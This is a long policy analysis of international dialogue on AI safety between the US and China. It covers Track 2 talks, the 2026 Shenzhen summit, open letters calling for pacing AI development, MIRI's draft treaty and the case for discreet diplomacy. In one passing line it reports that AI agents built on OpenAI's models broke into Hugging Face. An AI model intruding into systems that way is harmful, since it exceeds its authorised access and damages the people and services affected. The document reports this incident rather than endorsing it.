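China has talked to European governments about AI for several years. The EU and China discussed it at a high-level meeting on digital policy in Beijing in September 2023. During Xi's visit to Paris in May 2024, France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and its governance, which acknowledged the risks and supported a central role for the UN. These contacts have produced statements of principle but nothing comparable to an incident channel. Among unofficial efforts, the talks between Tsinghua's CISS and European experts most closely resemble the Brookings dialogue.

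Britain's links with China include a project for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. Their report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), proposes a global system centred on the UN and criticises export controls on AI technology. Contributors came from Britain, Germany, Brazil and elsewhere, but everyone in the group that wrote the text worked for a Chinese institution or the conference. The report is therefore better evidence of what Chinese experts could persuade foreigners to support than of a compromise between Britain and China.

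One contributor, Anna Abramova, came from the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, which trains many of Russia's diplomats. Her participation is one of the few public examples of a Russian joining unofficial work on AI safety with people from China and the West. Another is the CNAS project on testing military AI. Some talks may be private, especially since the invasion of Ukraine made it harder for Western institutions to work openly with Russian ones.

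Russia and China have closer official ties. In May 2024 Xi and Putin agreed to hold regular consultations on AI and open-source technology, mainly about helping each other develop the technology. Russia later joined WAICO. Russia and the US do not seem to have a dedicated dialogue on AI.

India's absence is more surprising because it has hosted a global AI summit and has a huge technology workforce. India and China both endorsed a statement on AI governance by the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025, but they don't appear to have a bilateral dialogue on AI. The World Internet Conference report lists no Indian institution among its contributors. Unofficial talks on AI between Indian and Chinese experts are also hard to find in public sources. Yet the two countries have good reason to discuss how an AI error might start a crisis, since both have nuclear weapons and they dispute their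 border.

The UN's disarmament research institute may be able to bring some of these countries together. It launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, which sent a delegation to Concordia AI's Beijing office in autumn 2025 to discuss safety and governance.

### Russia at the Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Putin met together for the first time on 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen. Xinhua published their joint text as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, and none mentions AI.

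Putin told reporters that day that the three leaders had also discussed the opportunities and threats AI creates, according to *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече* (2026) in Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* described Xi's remarks at the meeting at some length, including his call for open channels and ways to prevent and manage crises, but did not report him mentioning AI. The subject probably did come up, though Putin gave no sign that the leaders had agreed on anything. The Korea Times' *Takeaways from the historic summit between Trump, Xi and Putin* (2026) judged the whole meeting more symbolic than substantive.

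The three men were in Shenzhen for the annual summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies. Trump told Fox News that the leaders' dinner the night before had been mostly about AI, according to *Σύνοδος APEC* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα. At the summit, he promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate the technology. Xi and other Asian leaders wanted countries to share AI fairly and regulate it, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

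A week later, Putin said the summit had discussed broad international cooperation on the use of AI (Prime's *Путин рассказал, что на саммите АТЭС обсуждалось сотрудничество в области ИИ*, 2026). He seemed at least as interested in exports as in safety. In TASS's *Russia has global advantages in AI development sphere*, he said that Russian companies were ready to share their technology with partners and cited the country's plentiful energy, which data centres need, as an advantage. But Russia is not a leading developer of frontier AI, and all countries other than the US and China together have only about a tenth of the computing power that the UN panel counted.

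A better reason to include Russia is that it has nuclear weapons. In the fourth point of their declaration, the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Officials could use that dialogue to discuss AI in nuclear command systems, although the leaders did not ask for this in the declaration.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has proposed extending the 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons to the UK, France and Russia, so that it covers all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UK and France should find this easy, because in 2022 they joined the US in promising to keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise goes further than the US-China statement, because it also covers the information a leader relies on.

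Russia would be harder to include. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which was meant to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Outsiders do not know exactly how it works now or how much it relies on people, so Russia would have to say what it meant by "human control". The other four might reasonably ask for this explanation before accepting its signature.

A statement by all five recognised nuclear powers would still leave out India and Pakistan. A missile could travel between them in minutes, which gives their commanders less time to check a computer's warning than American or Chinese commanders would usually have. A statement open to any nuclear-armed state would be more useful for India and Pakistan, though the five might worry that it gave the others a form of recognition.

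### What middle powers can do

Middle powers are countries that can't compete with the US or China in building frontier AI but have enough money, expertise or diplomatic influence to affect how others use it. At a session during the Delhi summit, Eileen Donahoe, a former US envoy for digital freedom, argued that they could pool resources, try out new regulations and use their importance as customers to influence developers (Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). A company that wants to sell to dozens of governments may accept a common safety test even if its own government does not require one.

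Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, was more modest, saying that small states cannot dictate rules for systems built elsewhere but can turn research into workable policy. She cited aviation, where regulators decide how far apart aircraft must be on a runway only after extensive testing and simulation, and wanted similar evidence behind AI rules. She also wanted countries' standards to be compatible so that companies don't have to meet a different set in every market.

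Singapore has shown it can be a useful host. Experts from American and Chinese companies worked together on the Singapore Consensus, and Singapore belongs to the network of safety institutes, which does not include China. It has good relations with both governments, so a Chinese researcher can attend a meeting there without appearing to join an American project. As host, Singapore can choose the subject, invite people from smaller countries and keep a discussion going when the two governments are not speaking, but it can't make either of them accept the result.

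Middle powers also have trouble enforcing rules at home. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described a safety network that ASEAN created in 2025, when Malaysia was its chair. He warned that standards do nothing without an agency able to enforce them, and many of the region's governments would have to build one. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank suggested that developing countries could learn from exercises in which large technology companies attack a system to find its weaknesses.

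Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, thought the most serious danger was the race between the leading AI companies to build superintelligence. He called for a slowdown. The main weakness in the argument for middle powers is that a country like Malaysia can refuse to buy an unsafe model but can't stop an American or Chinese company from training one. The US and China still have the most influence over such companies.

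But a two-power arrangement would leave most of the world dependent on what those two governments decided. If they agreed to report only incidents that harmed each other's infrastructure, a dangerous agent could spread through Indonesian or Nigerian networks without either government having to report it. People in those countries would bear some of the risk with no say in the rules.

Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, proposed a wider system for reporting AI incidents, building on a common reporting framework that the OECD's members and partners were already developing. The system might eventually become an international response centre. The session did not settle what legal authority the centre would have. It would also need China, which is not an OECD member, and the US, which is wary of international control over AI. Washington and Beijing could get round this by setting up their channel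 first and using a reporting format that other countries could adopt. A country such as Indonesia could then receive the same warning as China without waiting for 193 governments to agree on a treaty.

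## The case that a public coalition is missing

Many people in the US-China dialogues know officials, but few of them can offer a politician votes, donations or friendly headlines. Some people see this as the main weakness of the existing work. Their argument has four steps:

1. Leaders act on AI partly because of pressure at home.
2. In Washington, the usual story about AI is that the United States is in a race with China and has to win.
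3. Unofficial dialogues don't contest that story in public, so a politician who supports cooperation faces organised opponents without organised allies.
4. A public coalition would provide the allies.

No prominent advocate seems to have made the whole argument, but people have defended each step. The first step applies more to the United States than to China, where leaders don't face competitive elections or independent campaigns, so the argument is mostly about changing US policy.

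### The race story

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story back to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon began citing competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a Californian bill on safety testing, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks, the specialist in Chinese technology, told Transformer that this was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

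The story also has a lot of money behind it. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that it says would help China. Supporters of cooperation don't seem to have anything of that size. The spending is good evidence for the first step, because companies probably wouldn't spend so much on pressure that didn't work.

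Some people who tell the story sincerely believe it, including some who work on AI safety. Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded two research organisations that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's thinking on China, so the article is not just an attack on the other side.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao explains how the race framing hinders cooperation. If policymakers think they are in a race, they put speed first, and sharing information about risks becomes politically sensitive. They may also mistake a rival's precautions for competitive moves. Anyone who proposes cooperation then appears to be giving up an advantage. At a 2026 forum in Shanghai, Xiao called the framing "strategically counterproductive".

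The story may also weaken people in China who want stricter safety rules. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. That is one person's remark, but an official in Beijing could plausibly be reluctant to slow anything down after reading the plan's opening.

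Xiao's criticism is also convenient for her government, which wants the US to lift its chip restrictions. She could still be right, but an American legislator will probably notice the overlap.

The disagreement is partly about what kind of race this is. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) writes that the Biden administration saw AI as a race the US could lead but not necessarily win, while the Trump administration thinks the US can and should win. If the winner will dominate the world, a delay of a few months could be disastrous. But if AI is more like electricity, which countries spent decades adopting, the US and China would lose very little by working together to prevent accidents.

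China's main plan for adopting AI fits the comparison with electricity better. It doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks). But Xi has told his country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, so the competition is real. The Common Dreams opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes too far in suggesting that the threat from China is "nothing more than a performative manipulation". A coalition would be more convincing if it admitted that the two countries are competing and argued that they can still cooperate on some risks.

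### The attacks on Bernie Sanders

In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill about the "existential threat" from AI and how the US and China could respond together. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described this as a break with both parties. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) and other accounts, the speakers included Xue Lan of Tsinghua, AI safety researcher Zeng Yi, and Future of Life Institute founder Max Tegmark.

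The speakers' proposals were modest. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, they thought the major AI powers should look for areas where they could cooperate, such as safety standards and technical protocols. But Fox News accused Sanders of "cozying up" to Chinese officials, and a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. In Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones.

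Within weeks, Bessent himself described planned AI talks with China as one of the main achievements of Trump's visit to Beijing. This counts against the argument, because the official talks went ahead without a public coalition. But a president can usually talk to a rival with less risk of looking weak than an opposition senator can. If a later president cancelled the talks, members of Congress who supported them would need their own allies to defend the talks.

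Sanders is also an unusual test case. According to Fox News, critics already thought his policies would slow data centre construction, and some of the hostility was probably about that. He was not completely alone, because Tegmark's institute runs public campaigns on AI, but it wants to prohibit superintelligence, a much more radical aim than talking to China.

### What public support would add

Supporters of a coalition hope it would show people that others agree with them. Suppose an engineer in Beijing and another in San Francisco both think their companies are moving too fast. Each assumes the other side is determined to win, so neither says anything. If both signed a public statement, along with hundreds of colleagues, each would learn the assumption was wrong.

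Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, made this point when he signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about slowing AI development. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once people "in China & the US and at the various labs" can see that the others want to slow down too. His comment appears in akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the letter's signatures and comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge", which means everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it.

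Closed meetings can create common knowledge only among the people who attend. Under the Chatham House Rule, a senator can't name the participants as supporters. With a public coalition, the senator could name the organisations that agree, ask them to brief colleagues and count on them to answer a hostile editorial.

Samm Sacks thinks the leaders could do some of this themselves. Sacks said in the Associated Press article *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), published a week before the September summit, that Trump and Xi "just need to create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. That would be quicker than building a coalition, but it might not last if either leader changed his mind.

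### Pacing the Frontier

"Pacing the Frontier" is the largest recent public effort by people who build AI. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies published it on 28 July 2026, about two weeks after agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The newsletter thezvi reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were mainly worried about AI systems that do AI research, because such systems might improve faster than people could understand or control them.

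The signatories wanted government help because no company or country wants to slow down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies want someone neutral to check that a slowdown is happening and hold them all to the same rules at the same time. Some signatories also mentioned antitrust law, which could make it risky for competitors to agree among themselves to slow down.

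The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. Of the 1,134 signatories at launch, 1,116 worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. No one from a Chinese company seems to have signed. By one estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, about 4% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, though support was much stronger among senior staff.

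Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder. In September, Amodei went further and called for a collective slowdown. The idea has therefore lasted longer than a single news story, but without a Chinese member, its supporters can't be a visible coalition across rival powers.

Some of the letter's backers also helped spread the story that the US and China are in an AI race. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that a group of allied countries should develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan. Both companies still restrict access to their products in China and say the US must protect its lead. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect the companies want everyone to slow down while America is ahead.

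### Calls for a ban and for red lines

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from late 2025, has many more signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which governments would lift only once most scientists agreed that the work could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly backed it. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The newsletter called them a "bipartisan coalition".

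The list includes researchers, public figures and ordinary members of the public, and the institute is still campaigning. It has had at least some Chinese support, since Zeng Yi signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. But individual signatures don't create a Chinese organisation that can keep making the demand in Beijing.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, is less sweeping. Its supporters want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits on AI and a way to enforce them. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley led the campaign. The signatories include Russell and Brian Tse of Concordia AI in Beijing.

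Of these campaigns, the Global Call probably comes closest to a visible coalition, because it has a specific public demand, organisations to keep it going and a supporter who runs a Chinese organisation. Its weakness is the deadline, because governments had not announced such an agreement by late November 2026, and if the campaign misses its date, it will have to persuade people that the goal is still realistic.

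### MIRI's draft agreement and its paper on China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), describes in detail what a ban would involve.

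The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and be the first members of its executive council. The agreement would divide training runs, the process of building a model from data, according to how much computation they use:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, countries would prohibit training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that amount.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would need approval and monitoring.
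- Below 10²² operations, developers would need no permission.

Limits on computation would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. The agreement would therefore also ban some research, and member countries would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have to find existing AI chips, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If a country ignored the rules, members could begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then take stronger measures to disrupt its work.

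Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing sensitive information, but they accept this because they think the alternative could kill everyone. They also admit that neither government currently has the political will. They believe leaders would act if they and the public understood the danger, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The draft is a detailed goal for a coalition but not itself a coalition, since it has four authors and no signatories from either government.

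In July 2026, MIRI also tried to answer the common objection that China would never cooperate with *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a three-page collection of statements by Chinese leaders and experts. In 2023, China's UN ambassador said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned about "reckless competition among countries". In July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for global rules based on consensus.

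These quotations are useful evidence that Chinese leaders recognise the problem, though MIRI, which selected them, wants a treaty. None of the officials quoted offers to stop developing AI. The ambassador's remark is closer to "Pacing the Frontier", because he wanted people to be able to stop AI but did not say they should stop it now.

### Would a coalition have to ask for a slowdown?

The main objection is that these efforts ask for too much. Most of their supporters want a ban, a slowdown or preparations for one. Many people who would support an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods don't want any of those. A legislator who joined such a coalition to support talks might have to defend a halt to AI development.

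China might not want a slowdown either. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings writes that Chinese companies think self-improving AI is still a long way off. They have fewer chips and are trying to catch up, so they have little reason to agree to slow down. According to the Associated Press, Trump's adviser David Sacks said China had "already rejected" a slowdown and the US could not verify Chinese promises. Both objections are much weaker if the proposal is only to hold talks. China can exchange information about cyberattacks without believing that superintelligence is near, and an emergency phone line doesn't require inspectors in data centres.

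Supporters of a coalition can answer the main objection by asking for less. "Pacing the Frontier" shows this can work, because people with very different views signed it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Dylan Moore wants the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors continue. Both could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing on whether to have one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

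A coalition could go a step further and ask only for official talks with a published agenda and regular meetings. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, has suggested goals for such talks, including an emergency line, a shared definition of a threat serious enough to justify slowing down, and a working group where the two countries explain how they use testing and restrictions. Xiao also prefers small practical steps, such as joint exercises and exchanges on safety testing, and thinks sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic. Her support would make it easier to find a Chinese partner for a modest demand than for a ban.

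Nate Soares of MIRI dislikes this kind of compromise. According to thezvi, he called "Pacing the Frontier" decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. He objected that readers might think "emerging risks" meant today's security problems, while some signatories meant human extinction. If he is right, a broader coalition might win small improvements but leave the public unaware of the greatest danger. But someone can campaign for a ban and support talks, as long as the coalition is clear about which it is asking for.

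Thezvi complained that many of the letter's opponents ignored the difference between preparing for a slowdown and starting one. Careful wording probably wouldn't protect a coalition for talks from the same problem, especially if its best-known members also wanted a ban. It would need prominent supporters who publicly opposed a slowdown.

Chatham House objects, more pessimistically, that lasting international rules for AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse for leaders than working together. If so, a coalition might achieve little before then. Dawn Song of Meta, who signed the letter, thinks this is a reason to start early, because nobody can safely invent a way to slow AI in the middle of an emergency. Governments might be willing to act after a disaster, but they would still need a workable plan and people on both sides who already knew each other.

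## The case for keeping the work quiet

The people who run the longest US-China dialogue on AI chose to avoid attention. In April 2024, Brookings wrote that its team and Tsinghua's had "deliberately worked with discretion", partly so that the two governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. A month later, two Americans on their way to the talks in Thailand asked DefenseScoop to hold its article until the meeting was over, to "protect the process". If they are right that these talks depend on discretion, a public coalition could damage the work it is meant to support.

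### Deniable ideas and tentative remarks

A government takes a risk when it discusses an idea before deciding what it thinks of it. If an American official asks whether China would accept some limit on military AI, Beijing may treat the question as an offer, and Congress may treat it as a concession. An outside expert can ask the same question more safely because, as Edelman told Brookings, governments have "total deniability". He compared Track 2 talks to a UN expert group on cybersecurity that he used to work with, whose conclusions governments could also ignore.

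In November 2023, for example, about six of America's most senior retired officers, including a former director of the National Security Agency, quietly met retired Chinese officers in Beijing, The Wire China (2024) reported. Biden was due to meet Xi a week later, and Pentagon and White House officials had asked the Americans to sound out the Chinese side. If the answers had been discouraging, Biden would have learned this without a public refusal just before the summit.

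Individuals need protection too. The "One dead American?" remark in the Thailand series could have ended the speaker's career if it had appeared with his name. Anonymity can also protect a proposal, since a good idea may become controversial because of who suggested it, according to guidance for organisers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank (Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*). For example, a plan for outside testing might lose support in Washington if people knew that a Huawei engineer had proposed it.

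These are good reasons to keep quiet about who said what, but they don't require the meeting itself to be secret. Governments can disown Edelman's ideas because he doesn't work for one, and they still could after he and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua discussed their dialogue on stage at a UN conference in 2026. The exception is when officials ask a private group to test an idea for them. If the White House's request to the retired officers had leaked before they met the Chinese, Beijing could have treated them as envoys, and the White House would have struggled to deny that they were.

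### Political risk at home

Americans who attend these meetings risk being accused of helping a rival. Guest and colleagues warned that critics might see the meetings as treacherous, and officials might see them as an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy. Either view could make participants less influential. The Pugwash Conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear arms control from 1957, had this problem. President Johnson's administration avoided dealing with Pugwash because it feared opponents would accuse it of talking to communist stooges.

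The reaction to Bernie Sanders's panel with Chinese scientists in April 2026 suggests the risk remains. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that Americans should ask questions about AI and child safety but shouldn't "partner with foreign adversaries" in those discussions. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, called the scientists Sanders's "Chinese allies".

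In June, three House Republicans asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns to slow American AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). They cited research in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, accuses Chinese state outlets, including China Daily and Global Times, of targeting American data centres and export controls. Such a campaign is very different from a closed meeting about nuclear weapons, but both newspapers also report on US-China talks about AI, so a friendly article in either could embarrass an American participant.

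Some Americans accept the risk. Three described their April 2026 trip to China under their own names, and two of them have strong security credentials. Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff, and Beall has testified before Congress on AI and national security. A young researcher without that background would be an easier target.

Former officials have also answered the charge by arguing that official talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is probably the best argument to use with a sceptical member of Congress, but it could cause trouble for Chinese participants, who would not want their government to read that Americans attend these talks to learn about China's weaknesses.

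Chinese participants face greater risks at home, but keeping a meeting out of the newspapers gives them only limited protection. Guest and colleagues doubt that organisers could or should hide participants' names from governments. Beijing probably knows who attended. If the former official in the Thailand talks is right about intelligence gathering, it probably also knows much of what they said.

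Official permission may protect Chinese scholars better than anonymity does. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan said it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China" (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). He was talking about the official dialogue, but a Chinese scholar deciding whether to accept an invitation would look for the same signal, and a public announcement by the two presidents is a very clear one. Anonymity can still protect a scholar from public criticism, and a few members of Tsinghua's team have asked not to be identified.

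### Outlasting a president

Brookings noted in 2024 that its dialogue had spanned two US administrations. The dialogue has since continued into Trump's second term, while the official talks that began under Biden lapsed. *Theories of change for Track II diplomacy*, in which the grant-maker Founders Pledge explains why it funds such talks, lists "hedging against political change" among the ways they can reduce risk. A low profile might help with this, since a new president has less reason to attack a project that his predecessor never boasted about.

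But well-publicised dialogues have lasted too. In October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held its fifteenth annual Track 2 dialogue on strategic security in Guizhou, China. The discussions were off the record, but the committee announced the dates, place, purpose and Chinese partner. If the meetings have been annual, the series began under Obama and has continued through every change of president since. Keeping quiet also didn't protect every dialogue. The Wire China reported that Track 2 talks between the two countries declined during Trump's first term and the pandemic. In 2026, some participants told KPBS that his second administration was less engaged with them than earlier ones.

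Funding probably matters more than publicity. A Pentagon agency spent about $5 million over 15 years supporting a Track 1.5 dialogue with China on nuclear weapons. The agency withdrew in 2019 because fewer Chinese participants were coming and China still wouldn't agree to official talks, according to CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The Brookings dialogue has used private money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, so a change in Pentagon policy can't end it in the same way.

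### IAPS's advice to organisers

The IAPS guidance is the most detailed public advice on running these meetings. It covers unofficial dialogues about catastrophic AI accidents, attended mainly by technical experts from the US, China and perhaps other countries. Guest and colleagues based it on studies of Pugwash and similar events, handbooks by experienced mediators, and their own knowledge of AI policy. They admitted having little experience of AI safety dialogues themselves.

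They advise organisers to invite well-connected people who are willing to look beyond official positions. The group should include hawks and doves, so that outsiders can't easily dismiss it as biased. Experts from other countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between two powers, but many of the obvious candidates come from American allies, which might make the Chinese participants feel outnumbered. Funding should come from neutral sources. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom critics considered sympathetic to communism.

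Guest and colleagues are firm that nobody should reveal who said what, but they are less sure about hiding who attended. Keeping the list private makes it easier for some people to come and prevents one controversial attendee from damaging the others' reputations. But it also makes the meeting less credible and denies participants public credit for working on safety. As a compromise, they suggest that organisers publish some names and say that they have left others out. Tsinghua's centre did this with its own team.

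They also suggest publishing a summary of the participants' conclusions so that people in each country can see that experts in the other are worried too. Supporters of a public coalition give much the same reason. One of the three authors, Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum, helps run IDAIS, a dialogue that publishes such summaries.

The guidance also warns that a safety meeting can backfire by making people more excited about powerful AI. It reports repeated cases of people reacting to warnings about AI by wanting their own group to develop it faster. It therefore advises organisers to keep the discussion on safety and spend little time on military uses, because people tend to think of national security as a contest only one side can win. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began with military AI and has lasted seven years, so this advice may be too cautious for security experts, though it could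 still suit a meeting of computer scientists.

More recent advice is mostly about what to discuss and whom to invite. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a follow-up published by IAPS, covers which subjects participants could discuss without leaking sensitive information. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing more scientists, technical experts and people from industry into Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks. This would make the discussions better informed, but more participants would have employers' secrets to protect, so organisers would need clearer confidentiality rules.

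### What publication costs

IDAIS publishes names as well as conclusions, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a FAR.AI web page, shows which statements each scientist signed. The group doesn't seem to have lost access in China by publishing this, since senior officials have met some of its scientists in both Beijing and Shanghai.

But a public text probably has some drawbacks. Serving officers and others who can't put their names to it may stay away, and a list of signatories doesn't show who declined. A text that everyone has to sign also leaves out unfinished ideas. Scientists can agree publicly that AI shouldn't help terrorists build weapons, but American and Chinese security experts would find it much harder to sign a joint account of how their own militaries might start a war by accident, which is one of the subjects the Brookings and Tsinghua teams study.

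Participants in the digital economy dialogue keep their discussions off the record but publish their agreement. They can speak freely, though a critic can still quote the agreement's trade requests against them.

Brookings also publishes more than its talk of discretion suggests. The Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2024* lists the subjects of a closed meeting and the kinds of people who attended. A senator could therefore learn that a dialogue exists, what it is for and often what its participants concluded, without finding out who said what, so confidentiality is not the main reason a senator might never have heard of it.

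Sometimes even the existence of a meeting has to be secret, as it might have been for the retired officers in Beijing. But the secrecy can be temporary. Pacific Forum (2024), a think tank that ran the Pentagon-funded nuclear dialogue for most of its duration, later published an account that named the American sponsors and the two Chinese partners, one affiliated with the Chinese military and the other with the foreign ministry. Pacific Forum also reported that serving officers had attended in a private capacity.

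### Accountability and the appearance of scandal

Guest and colleagues concede that confidentiality "may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways". Suppose someone from an AI company argues at a closed meeting that only serious accidents should be reported, to spare her employer embarrassment. If the group adopts the idea, people outside may see the recommendation without knowing whose interests it served. Guest and colleagues still think confidentiality is worth it for unofficial talks between experts, but that it might do more harm than good in meetings between governments.

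The Pentagon could at least judge the nuclear dialogue it funded, and it ended the funding when it was dissatisfied. Private foundations can do the same, but they don't answer to voters. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by, because a government that adopts an idea from Track 2 has no reason to say where it came from. Most claims of success therefore come from the participants, some of them anonymous.

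The organisers' replies to sceptics are modest. Edelman told Hass that Track 2 could never claim more access than official diplomacy but might contribute better ideas. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that he understood the pessimists and went into every meeting with "my eyes wide open". These are reasonable answers, but an outsider can't check them. It would help if the organisers published each dialogue's proposals and later reported which ones had been dropped. They could do this without naming any speakers.

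Secrecy can also make an ordinary meeting look like a scandal. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the organisers of the 2023 Geneva meetings between AI companies and Chinese experts briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand. When the Financial Times asked about the meetings, the Chinese embassy in London said China supported efforts to discuss AI governance. Yet after the newspaper revealed them, Cohen's headline said American firms had "worked covertly" with Chinese experts. Salman Shaikh, whose group convened the meetings, told the Financial Times that the main aim was to highlight the risks and opportunities the two countries share, but readers were already hearing about the meetings as a secret.

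Critics attacked Sanders's panel even though he had announced it in advance, so openness wouldn't have prevented all criticism. But the companies in Geneva also had to explain why they hadn't told anyone. They would have avoided that with a short public notice like the one the National Committee published about its meeting in Guizhou.

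## The case for narrow cooperation or none, and what could be shared safely

Advocates of a public coalition and advocates of quiet talks both think the United States and China should cooperate more on AI. Others doubt it, including some Americans who fear that cooperation would make their country lose its lead and some Chinese who fear that it would keep China in second place.

### The American sceptics

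The most detailed sceptical case is *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which Chris McGuire wrote before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He accepted talks but wanted them to cover only safety, with export controls off the agenda, while Washington tightened those controls as far as it could. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, and had earlier been the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

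He put China about eight months behind the United States in AI and thought much tighter controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. Chinese companies can still buy some American chips, use others through cloud services, smuggle chips through third countries or make their own with American technology. By his figures, China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026.

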